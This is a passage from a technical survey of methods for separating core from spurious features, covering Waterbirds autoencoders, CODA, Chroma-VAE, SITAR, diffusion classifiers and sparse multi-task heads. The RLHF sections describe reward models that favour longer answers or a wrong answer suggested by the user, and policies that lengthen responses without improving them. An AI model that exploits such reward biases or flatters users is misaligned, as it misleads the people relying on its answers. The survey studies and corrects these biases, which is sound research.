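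Darbinyan and colleagues avoid this problem by upsampling, repeating images from the smaller groups until all four groups are the same size. Bird and background are then independent in the data, so a perfect split has an HSIC of zero. But upsampling adds no new images, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land has to appear about 62 times to match the 3,498 landbirds on land.

### How much the split gained

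After training the autoencoder, the researchers discarded z_back and z_rest and fitted a linear classifier to z_label. They also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which z_label varies most, and kept the top 20. They reasoned that the encoder has to shrink spurious directions to keep them out of z_label, so most of the remaining variation should be core. To estimate a ceiling for each encoder, they fitted linear classifiers to test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, and tested each classifier on the test images left out of its fit.

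| Worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Label part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Label part, top 20 components | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Estimated ceiling | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

On ResNet-50, the split closed most of the gap and, with PCA, also raised average accuracy from 83.1% to 93.9%. PCA on the original representation lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because its directions of greatest variation include the background. DINOv2 also gained about five points from the split, although deleting coordinates had failed on that model. On RegNetY, the label-based step alone did no better than deleting coordinates, and only the PCA step improved accuracy further.

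On ResNet-50, a linear classifier fitted to all three parts together had a worst-group accuracy about six points higher than one fitted to z, even though a reversible linear map should leave the two roughly equal. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder lost some information, which happened to include spurious features. Some of the benefit may therefore come from imperfect reconstruction rather than from the split.

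The estimated ceiling of 82.9% also depends on how the classifier is fitted. It comes from classifiers with no penalty on their weights, while DFR's L1-penalized head reached 88.2% on the same kind of encoder with no split. The autoencoder experiments show that a linear map can largely separate bird from background, but they do not show that separating them works better than reweighting. They also cover only one, artificial dataset.

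### CODA, a nonlinear relative

Linear maps cannot separate features that an encoder has combined nonlinearly. *CODA* (Ou and Zhang, 2024) trains two nonlinear encoders on the image itself. One produces a code that a "decoy" classifier uses to predict the spurious feature, and the other encodes everything else. A decoder reconstructs the image from both codes. The training loss penalizes information in the spurious code more heavily than information in the other code, which encourages the encoders to store only what the decoy classifier needs in the spurious code and the rest in the other. The loss has no explicit penalty for dependence between the codes.

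Ou and Zhang tested the split on red and green handwritten digits. The label was whether the digit was at least five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the link between color and label was reversed at test time. A new classifier using the spurious code predicted the color of every test image correctly but had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on the label. A classifier using the other code had a worst-group accuracy of 71.3% on the label, close to the 75% that the flipped labels allow. It predicted color correctly only 41.4% of the time, possibly below 50% because it was inferring color from the digit using the link that had been reversed.

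CODA combines the core code of one image with the spurious codes of others and decodes the combinations into new images, such as the same digit in another color. It then trains a new classifier to give consistent answers on these images, rather than predicting from the core code alone. On CelebA, adding CODA to standard training raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.7%, but adding it to group DRO, which already uses the same labels, raised it only from 88.2% to 89.3%. Ou and Zhang acknowledge that labeling the spurious feature can be costly.

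### A reward model with two heads

Answer length needs no human labeling, since a program can count the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, and the chatbot, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly. If r(y) is the score of response y, the usual loss for a pair is

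−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

People often choose the longer response, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes longer answers without making them better. Here quality is the core feature and length is the spurious one, like the background in the bird images.

Chen and colleagues give the reward model two linear heads on a shared representation, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Unlike Darbinyan and colleagues, they train the whole network and not just the part after a frozen encoder. Their loss has three components. The first is the usual one with the sum of the two scores in place of r:

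L_rank = −log σ(r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected)).

Together the heads therefore have to explain people's choices, including any preference for length. The second component decides which head does what. If ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses, then

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score has a perfect one. The third component is |w_Q · w_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. It is zero when the heads use perpendicular directions in the shared representation. Setting w_Q to zero would also make it zero, so the researchers fix the scale of both weight vectors. After training, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

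They used about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-rated conversations, and Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Longer responses had won 66% of the test comparisons, and the change looks smaller when these are separated from the rest:

| Accuracy when people chose | The longer response | The shorter response |
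|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN's quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people chose the shorter response, the quality head was still wrong more often than right. The figures imply that it scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, down from 78%. This can happen even if the overall correlation between score and length is zero, because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while each comparison involves a single prompt. A tendency to favor longer responses to the same prompt can be offset by an opposite tendency across prompts.

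The policies nevertheless improved. Chen and colleagues trained many of them with two reinforcement learning algorithms and had GPT-4 compare their responses with Vicuna's. GPT-4 tends to favor long responses, so they compared policies of similar average length. From about 210 tokens upward, ODIN's best policies beat the best ones trained with a standard reward model, even though the standard ones had length penalties and more tuning. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses at each of three lengths, by a larger margin at greater lengths, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

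### When length and quality belong together

ODIN has no equivalent of Darbinyan and colleagues' upsampling. It removes the score's correlation with length on the original comparisons, which is safe only if quality and length are unrelated. Suppose that both are on a standard scale and have a correlation of 0.5. The score quality − 0.5 · length then has no correlation with length. An answer with quality 1 and length 2 would score 0 and lose to an answer with quality 0.5 and length 0, so the penalty would have replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias against them.

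One could instead balance the data so that longer responses win as often as shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues (2024) tried this, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews their results. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, although Bu and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of only 3.2 points with the same method and data. Balancing the bird data removes a link between bird and background that the experimenters created, but balancing answer lengths can also discard comparisons in which the longer response won because it was more complete.

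Bu and colleagues also found that two-head splits and length balancing more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people want a longer answer. Their method, ALBM, keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. After the same amount of training, ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o against a policy trained with a standard reward model, and lost 28%. Their reimplementation of ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, but its answers were also shorter (206 tokens on average against 261), so this was not the equal-length comparison used in the original ODIN experiments. In a 2026 reimplementation by Kim and colleagues, ODIN did worse than a standard reward model and even worse than the policy before training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this run may have failed. The evidence for ODIN outside the original experiments is therefore weak, but these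 results do not clearly refute it.

Longer responses can also be worse than shorter ones. In *Unlocking the Critic*, a September 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, the shortest tenth of the responses were correct 92% of the time, and those that hit the length limit only 14%. A model that scored the responses gave lower scores to longer ones, which was mostly justified. Using these scores as rewards without correcting for length made the policy's responses 35% shorter. The full correction made them 34% longer, while one partial correction made them 4% shorter and another made them 13% longer.

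Newer reward models show a bias against long answers, which is what too strong a correction for length would produce. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favored the padded answers, while several leading models sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. The developers of these models had chosen their training data to reduce the preference for long answers, so an ODIN-style penalty did not cause the bias.

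Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error with a single linear step. They averaged the representations of padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to a unit vector p. They then replaced each representation h with h − (p·h)p, which removes its component along p. Because both sets of answers are correct, the difference between them should reflect length rather than quality. Choosing the examples this way serves the same purpose as upsampling the birds.

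In a further test, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to a mathematics problem. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007, and the chosen answers were correct 62.8% of the time instead of 62.1%. Measuring within prompts matters because a pooled correlation can hide the remaining dependence on length. When Lamparth and colleagues tested an earlier correction, which subtracts a fitted length curve from the scores, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 but the correlation within prompts grew stronger.

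ODIN's penalty also measures only linear relationships. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits the relation between length and reward with a small model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to tell from the reward model's representations which of two responses is longer. It penalizes the reward model according to how much better the classifier predicts the true label than a label drawn at random from the batch. Removing more of the correlation between reward and length does not necessarily produce a better policy. This method reduced the correlation only from 0.533 to 0.468, but the resulting policy averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for ALBM and 61.4% for a simple length penalty.

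### Flattery, formatting and hedging

Li and colleagues' method works for any feature that a program or person can label. They added a few comparisons to the training data in which a bold or list-formatted version of a response beat the same response without that formatting. A standard reward model then favored bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. The penalty lowered these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. To test flattery, they inserted "Yes, you are right" into 80% of the training pairs, placing it in the preferred response 70% of the time. In this setting, the penalty raised accuracy on test pairs with a flattering wrong answer from 79.7% to 86.2%.

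These are easy cases, since the experimenters inserted the spurious feature and could identify it exactly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of inserted phrase to test a split closer to the bird autoencoder. Its encoder produces a spurious part and a "bias-free" part, and an HSIC penalty makes the bias-free part independent of the label for the spurious feature. The method's lowest accuracy was 63% when the link between flattery and correctness varied at test time, compared with 47% for a standard reward model and 49% for random scores. In a second test, on shoe reviews, reward models reached 60% with the bias-free part, 53% with the spurious part and 55% with both, so discarding the spurious part helped.

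Ng and colleagues prove that the bias-free part is identifiable if the spurious latents vary enough with the label. But they define that part as the largest set of latents independent of the label. If the label were answer length, any aspect of quality that tends to come with longer answers would count as spurious under this definition, and even a perfect split would discard it.

Fein and colleagues looked for biases in reward models that nobody had deliberately inserted. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing a linear direction for doubt reduced this bias in all five models, and the same approach reduced a preference for certain answer positions in three of them. The approach did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, it favored a wrong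 answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to endorse wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to endorse right ones or had other drawbacks.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot with a penalty on length, and as they increased the penalty, its average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The chatbot also became more confident in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have shown the damage. They did not run this experiment on ODIN, but they reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, including ODIN, and found none with enough reported measurements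 to rule out the same effect.

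## Confining the shortcut to a small part of the latent space: Chroma-VAE

Darbinyan and colleagues' autoencoder needs a background label for every training image. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) try to get a similar split using only the class labels. They connect a classifier to one part of an autoencoder's latents, expecting the spurious feature to collect there because it is the easiest feature to predict the label from. They then discard that part and predict from the rest.

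### A variational autoencoder cut in two

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that pays a price for the information in its code. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent. A random draw from these normal distributions gives the code z, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

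ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The expectation E[log p(x | z)] is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z | x), is from a standard normal distribution. For a single latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the divergence is zero but the latent carries no information. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.2, the divergence is about 3.1, so using the latent this way improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that.

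Chroma-VAE divides the latents into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and trains in two stages:

1. Train the encoder, the decoder and a classifier together. The decoder receives both parts, but the classifier receives only μ₁, the mean of z₁.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the classifier and train a new one to predict the label from μ₂.

The loss in the first stage is

−Σ [ELBO(x) + λ · log p(y | μ₁(x))],

summed over the training images. The weight λ is needed because an image has thousands of pixels and only one label, so the ELBO would otherwise swamp the classification term. The partition fraction is

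z_p = dim(z₁) / (dim(z₁) + dim(z₂)).

With 32 latents and z_p = 1/4, the classifier receives 8 latents, and the other 24 serve only for reconstruction.

Yang and colleagues check the split with partial reconstructions. They keep μ₂, replace z₁ with several different samples of random noise and decode each result. If the images keep the original's shape but vary in color, z₁ holds the color and z₂ holds the shape.

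### Why the classifier's part attracts the shortcut

Colored digits, a benchmark Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, illustrate the argument. As in Ou and Zhang's test of CODA, the label is whether a digit is at least five, with a quarter of the labels flipped, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Color agrees with the final label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the reversed test.

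Without the image, the label has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the color removes about 0.53 bits, while knowing whether the digit is at least five removes about 0.19. When the two predict different labels, the color is correct three times out of four, so even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would always follow the color. If z₁ already encodes color, adding the digit class provides only another 0.07 bits, so it would reduce the classification loss only slightly. The decoder also gets the color from z₁, so a second copy in z₂ would increase the KL term without improving the reconstruction.

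Whether a digit is at least five also takes just one bit to store, but the encoder has to learn to compute it from the shapes of ten digits, whereas color is visible in almost any colored pixel. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how "available" it is, meaning how likely a network is to use it beyond what the statistics alone would suggest. Chroma-VAE requires a spurious feature that is predictive, available and compact.

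The size of z₁ matters too. When Yang and colleagues raised z_p to 3/4 on the colored digits, z₁ encoded the digit as well as the color, leaving little in z₂ to predict from.

### Blue patches and colored digits

Yang and colleagues tested the bottleneck idea on CelebA by pasting a small blue square onto 90% of the images of blond people. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognize blond hair, froze it and trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from its hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the square sharply but produced nearly the same face for every image with a square. In heat maps, a classifier with only 4 hidden units responded mainly to the square, while classifiers with 32 or 128 units also responded to other parts of the image.

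They then trained Chroma-VAE on the same task and moved the squares at test time:

| Accuracy | Squares on all blond people | No squares | Squares on all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₁ | 99.6% | 92.3% | 6.0% |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₂ | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Reference classifier that ignores the square | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

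The classifier on z₁ failed in the same way as a classifier trained the standard way, while the classifier on z₂ lost only a few points when the squares moved. The z₂ classifier still did worse than the reference classifier, which suggests that z₁ had encoded some useful information about hair along with the square.

The results on colored digits were similar:

| Accuracy | Training correlation | Reversed correlation |
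|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| VAE with a classifier on all latents | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| VAE trained without labels, then a classifier | 89.7% | 11.4% |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₁ | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z₂ | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Classifier trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Ceiling for shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Reconstructing the image does not by itself prevent shortcut learning, since both ordinary VAEs did worse than standard training when the correlation was reversed. The partition explains Chroma-VAE's advantage, though probably not all of it, because Chroma-VAE also beat the classifier trained on black-and-white digits, which had no color to exploit. Its second classifier may also have helped. It was a k-nearest-neighbor vote, which gives an image the most common label among the k training images with the most similar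 codes. With k equal to the square root of the number of training images, each prediction uses many neighbors and the flipped labels tend to cancel out, whereas a neural network can memorize them.

The choice of classifier may also matter for a more worrying reason, which is that z₂ still contains spurious information at a reduced scale. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) propose this explanation in *Shortcut Invariance* after finding that Chroma-VAE loses most of its robustness when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces the nearest-neighbor vote. Suppose one latent in z₂ is ±1 depending on the digit and another is ±0.05 depending on the color. Images that differ only in color are then 0.1 apart, while images that differ only in digit are 2 apart, so nearest neighbors mostly share the digit. But a linear classifier can multiply the color latent by 20 and recover the shortcut in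 full. Yang and colleagues' own measurements are compatible with this explanation, since switching the color of every training image changed the latents in z₂, though less than those in z₁.

### Training without minority images

Lee and colleagues had built completely correlated datasets to test classifiers trained to disagree, and Yang and colleagues used the same setting for two CelebA tasks and for Dominoes with coats and dresses. Their main competitor was Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a classifier briefly and then trains another with extra weight on the images that the initial one got wrong. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

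| | Standard training | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender spurious) | 64.2% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 28.3% | 82.0% / 54.4% |
| Attractive (smile spurious) | 62.5% / 21.5% | 64.7% / 30.0% | 66.9% / 53.1% |
| Dominoes | 50.4% / 0.6% | 50.6% / 0.8% | 78.5% / 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 85.0% / 10.3% | 64.2% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 57.8% |

JTT did little better than standard training on the first three tasks because there were no minority images to give extra weight to. Chroma-VAE does not need such images, and Yang and colleagues argue that it should work even better as the correlation gets stronger, since the shortcut then predicts the label more completely.

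Random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 50% on any of these tasks. The result on Dominoes is clearly better than that, but the worst-group results on CelebA are only a few points better.

The partition was also less narrow than the bottleneck argument suggests. In all four experiments z_p was 1/2, which on CelebA gave the classifier 64 latents, surely enough to encode hair color as well as gender. A shortage of space is therefore unlikely to explain the split. More probably, once z₁ encoded gender, which predicted every training label, the classification loss was close to zero and no longer pushed z₁ to encode anything else.

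The chest X-rays are the most realistic test. Yang and colleagues combined about 20,000 images from two collections, chosen so that 90% of the images from one showed pneumonia and 90% of those from the other did not. X-ray machines leave characteristic marks in the background, so a classifier can identify the source of an image and guess the diagnosis from it. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the standard classifier's average benefited from a cue that works for most of the images. But 59.9% is poor for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a classifier that is nearly guessing will have similar accuracy in every group. Yang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the VAE, which does not model X-rays well enough to preserve all the signs of disease. A pixel-based loss also gives little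 weight to a faint sign in a small part of the lung.

### Why more pressure toward independence made it worse

A popular way to separate features without labels is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. The standard normal distribution treats all latents as independent, so a heavier penalty is supposed to push each independent feature into its own latent. When Yang and colleagues tried this with Chroma-VAE on colored digits, accuracy fell:

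| β | Training correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

They explain that color and digit both correlate with the label, and therefore with each other, so a method that looks for independent features cannot separate them.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this problem: under some smoothness assumptions, a VAE with independent latents can match the distribution of correlated data only if its code is entangled. Suppose that half of the birds in a dataset are waterbirds and 95% of all birds have the matching background. A VAE with independent latents for the bird and the background would generate mismatched scenes half the time instead of 5% of the time, so it would fit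 the data badly. It can reproduce the right proportions exactly if one latent stores the bird and the other stores whether the background matches, because these two properties are independent. But changing the bird latent alone then changes the background too, which makes the code entangled. Storing the background and the match would fit just as well, so the data do not determine which feature gets a latent of its own.

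They then trained thousands of VAEs, including β-VAEs and five related types, on images of simple objects. In one dataset, they made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle. They measured how hard each pair of features was to separate, with higher scores meaning harder. Size and angle scored 0.38 under the strongest correlation and 0.08 without it, while a typical uncorrelated pair scored 0.09. The models typically used one latent for size and angle changing together and another for deviations from that pattern, much like the bird code above. Labels for 100 images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single feature often separated the features perfectly, even without labels.

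However, Chroma-VAE's accuracy may have declined because a high β penalizes encoding any information, so z₂ gradually stopped encoding the digit. The correlation between color and digit class does not seem to be the main reason. If a larger β had caused z₂ to encode color, accuracy would have risen under the training correlation and fallen under the reversed one, but it fell under both, reaching chance at β = 100. The correlation in this dataset is also only 0.4, so much of the information about the digit is not available from color.

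Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is the sum of three quantities: the information that the latents carry about the image, the dependence among the latents, and the mismatch between each latent's overall distribution and the standard normal. Raising β increases the penalty on all three. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) raises β only on the dependence and finds that large values of β can then be useful. Its method also recovered the right features in a toy dataset where two of them were correlated, so correlation doesn't always lead to the failures that Träuble and colleagues observed, though it strongly tends to.

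The Chroma-VAE argument does not address a further difficulty that arises when digit and garment are completely correlated. If z₁ encodes the digit in a Dominoes image, the decoder can already infer whether the garment is a coat or a dress, so z₂ could save information by describing only *which* coat or dress it is. An ideal code could then use the same z₂ values for both kinds of garment, and z₂ would not distinguish them. The 73.8% worst-group accuracy shows that the actual VAE did not compress the images that far, which means the method depends partly on its autoencoder being less than optimal.

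### When the core feature is the cheaper one

Chroma-VAE needs no group labels because it assumes that the spurious feature is easier to encode than the core feature. The training procedure does not check this assumption. When the digit and garment in the Dominoes training data are completely correlated, treating the garment as spurious instead of the digit would change neither the data nor the trained model.

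Chroma-VAE's second classifier identified the garment correctly at least 73.8% of the time in every group, so it followed the digit at most 26.2% of the time on images where the two disagree. If the digit were the core feature, the second classifier's worst-group accuracy would therefore be at most 26.2%. In the group where standard training scored 0.6% on the garment, it would score 99.4% on the digit, and the correction would have lowered that accuracy to at most 26.2%.

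This can also happen when the spurious feature is complicated. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to colored digits by placing patterns from a bank of random ones in the rightmost column of pixels. The watermarks predicted the label well, but using them required memorizing the bank, so the digit's shape was the simpler feature. Networks relied mainly on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark with more data. Nobody seems to have tried Chroma-VAE on these images, but at an intermediate size z₁ would probably encode the digit, leaving the second classifier with the watermark. Pal and colleagues point out a similar risk when the training data have no spurious feature, since z₁ would then encode core information.

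Partial reconstructions can catch some of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing enough latents for a good reconstruction, then adjusting z_p until the shortcut appears only in z₁. This works only if a person can recognize the shortcut in the images, which is a form of supervision even though it requires no group labels. When the shortcut is unknown, they suggest tuning by average accuracy, and they found that most small values of z_p worked.

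### Detailed backgrounds and stronger generative models

Yang and colleagues doubted that the method would work on Waterbirds, because a background contains a lot of information. A classifier needs only one bit of it, water or land, which z₁ could easily hold. But to reconstruct the image, the autoencoder also has to store the waves, trees and shoreline. If those details end up in z₂, the second classifier can infer the type of background from them.

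Pal and colleagues later tested Chroma-VAE on completely correlated Waterbirds, without pretraining. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 23.9% for standard training. They conclude that partitioning the latents is brittle when the shortcut is detailed and spread across the image. But Chroma-VAE's average accuracy was 70.5%, well above both the 56.8% of standard training and the 50% expected from a classifier that followed only the background. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a classifier that ignored the image and randomly answered "landbird" 89% of the time would average about 72%, with a worst-group accuracy of 11%. Chroma-VAE's results are much closer to these figures, so z₂ may have contained little usable information about either the bird or the background. The method also did poorly on tumor tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data, where staining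 differs from one hospital to another, with an accuracy of 74.5% compared with 81.6% for standard training.

Pal and colleagues' own method, SITAR, keeps all the latents of a β-VAE but makes the classifier less sensitive to some of them. It measures the correlation vⱼ between each latent and the label, adds random noise to each latent in proportion to vⱼ, and trains the classifier to give correct and consistent answers despite the noise. On colored digits, the latent with the highest correlation (about 0.72) controlled color. Even when color always matched the label in training, SITAR's accuracy was 70.3% under the reversed correlation, compared with 0% for standard training. Its worst-group accuracy on completely correlated data was 58.9% for blond hair and 31.0% for Waterbirds.

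SITAR replaces the assumption that the shortcut takes little latent capacity to encode with the assumption that it is concentrated in the latents most correlated with the label. If a core feature occupied a single latent, SITAR would add the noise to that feature instead. SITAR also needs a β of at least 1 to isolate the color in one latent, whereas Chroma-VAE worked about equally well at 0.5 and 1, because its classifier determines which part of the latent space encodes the color. SITAR did much better on Waterbirds when Pal and colleagues applied it to the representation of a pretrained ResNet-50, reaching 87.3%. But the training set for that experiment included minority images, and DFR had already reached 92.9% with the same kind of encoder.

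Yang and colleagues suggested replacing the VAE with a stronger generative model, such as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use diffusion models without splitting the representation. They train one to model p(x | y), the distribution of images given the label. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model predict the noise once for each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest error. They trained this classifier from scratch on the original datasets, which include minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.4% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA, compared with 32.2% and 50.5% for standard training.

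This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose class-conditional generative classifier scored only 4.0% when the blue squares moved to the people without blond hair. The difference could come from the stronger model or from the kind of shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak find that their approach favors features that agree with the label consistently, and a blue square that appears on 90% of one class and never on the other is very consistent. In a simplified setting with normally distributed features, their approach avoided the spurious feature when the core feature had little noise, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when the core feature was noisier.

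The two papers agree that learning to model images is not enough on its own. On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak added an objective for modeling the text, p(x), to an ordinary classifier, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed, going from 35.7% to 35.4%. Modeling p(x | y) raised it to 61.4%, although average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Li et al. also say that classifying images with diffusion models takes an impractical amount of computation, because every candidate label requires many passes through the network.

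Other work uses diffusion models to expose the shortcut rather than to classify images directly. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains one on the biased dataset and generates new images with the same bias. A classifier trained on these images plays a similar role to Chroma-VAE's first classifier, but its errors guide the training of another model instead of determining which latents to discard. *RoentMod* (2025) edits real chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in diagnostic models. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) is closer to Chroma-VAE. It separates the representation of a large pretrained model into components, and can remove a spurious one by projection or generate images in which only that component changes. However, it relies on metadata, or on a person who labels clusters of the generated images, to decide which components are spurious. Chroma-VAE was designed to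 avoid this kind of supervision.

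## Sparse prediction heads trained on many tasks

Chroma-VAE uses a single label and assumes that the spurious feature is the easiest to encode. Other methods assume that each prediction task depends on only a few features, and that different tasks depend on different ones. They train one encoder for many tasks and give each task its own sparse head, in which most weights are zero. These heads can predict well only if the encoder represents the features separately.

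### Sparsity with a single task

With only one task, sparsity does not favor the core feature. Suppose that a core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, both in training and at test time, while a spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in training but only 10% at test time. Suppose also that the representation separates the two perfectly, with one latent for each. A head that can use only one latent will use the spurious one, because it gives higher training accuracy, and the head's accuracy will fall to 10% at test time.

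A head with access to both latents would do no better. If the two features make independent errors, the best weights are proportional to the log-odds that each feature is right, which are about 2.2 for the core feature and 2.9 for the spurious one. The head would therefore follow the spurious feature whenever the two disagree.

Sparsity can even do harm when several latents carry core information. Add a second core feature that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Together the two core features outweigh the spurious one (4.4 against 2.9), which now decides only when they disagree with each other:

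| Head | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One latent (the spurious one) | 95% | 10% |
| All three latents | 98.1% | 82.8% |

DFR, likewise, relies on its balanced data and not on its L1 penalty to favor the core feature.

Sparsity can reduce the number of labeled examples a head needs if each feature has its own latent. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) simulated a representation with 100 features and a label that depended on five of them. They compared it with a randomly rotated copy in which every latent mixed all the features. With 25 examples, L1-penalized regression on the unmixed latents explained more than half of the variance in the labels, while the alternatives explained almost none. L1-penalized regression needed 50 examples to reach its best performance on the unmixed latents and 150 on the rotated copy.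 Its advantage on the unmixed latents shrank when the label depended on more of the features. With a penalty on squared weights, the rotation made no difference.

### Why several tasks reveal the axes

An ordinary linear head makes the same predictions from a representation and from any invertible linear mixture of it, so its accuracy cannot show whether the features are separate. The number of nonzero weights can. Take β for the bird and g for the background as before, with the entangled latents z₁ = β + g and z₂ = β − g. Three tasks with different targets need these weights:

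| Target | Weights on β and g | Weights on z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2β (bird only) | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2g | 0, 2 | 1, −1 |
| 3β + g (both) | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |

The heads need four nonzero weights in total with the separate features and six with the entangled latents. The third task needs two weights either way, so the difference comes from the tasks that use one feature without the other.

Lachapelle and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that there are m true features, f(x), and that the label in each task depends on W·f(x), where the weights W differ from task to task. The features with nonzero weights form the task's support, S. The learner does not know the features, the weights or the supports. The theorem assumes unlimited data and infinitely many tasks, and it requires the following:

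- Different values of W·f(x) give different label probabilities.
- The features vary enough that no linear combination of them is zero on every image. Complete correlation between bird and background violates this, because β − g is then always zero.
- The tasks' weights span all m dimensions, so that no direction in the feature space goes unused.
- Among tasks with the same support, the weights vary so freely that no fixed combination of them equals zero with positive probability. Drawing them from a normal distribution with a full-rank covariance is enough.
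- For every feature j, the tasks that do not use j together use all the other features.

The last condition means that for any two features, some task uses the first without the second. By Lachapelle and colleagues' bound, if each of six features enters a task independently with probability ½, 30 tasks satisfy the condition with probability above 99%.

Now take an encoder f̂ whose heads fit every task perfectly while using no more latents than the true supports require. Under these assumptions,

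f̂(x) = D·P·f(x),

where P is a permutation matrix and D is an invertible diagonal matrix. Each learned latent is one true feature, possibly rescaled, and the latents come in an unknown order. The features may be statistically dependent, unlike in the VAEs that Träuble and colleagues studied, where correlated features ended up entangled.

### How the proof works

The proof counts nonzero weights, as in the table:

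1. Since the heads fit every task and both features and tasks vary enough, the two representations differ only by an invertible matrix M, with f(x) = M·f̂(x). A task with true weights W therefore has weights W·M on the learned latents.
2. Let N_k be the set of true features for which column k of M has a nonzero entry. A task with support S needs latent k whenever S and N_k overlap. The contributions could cancel only by coincidence, which the free variation of the weights rules out.
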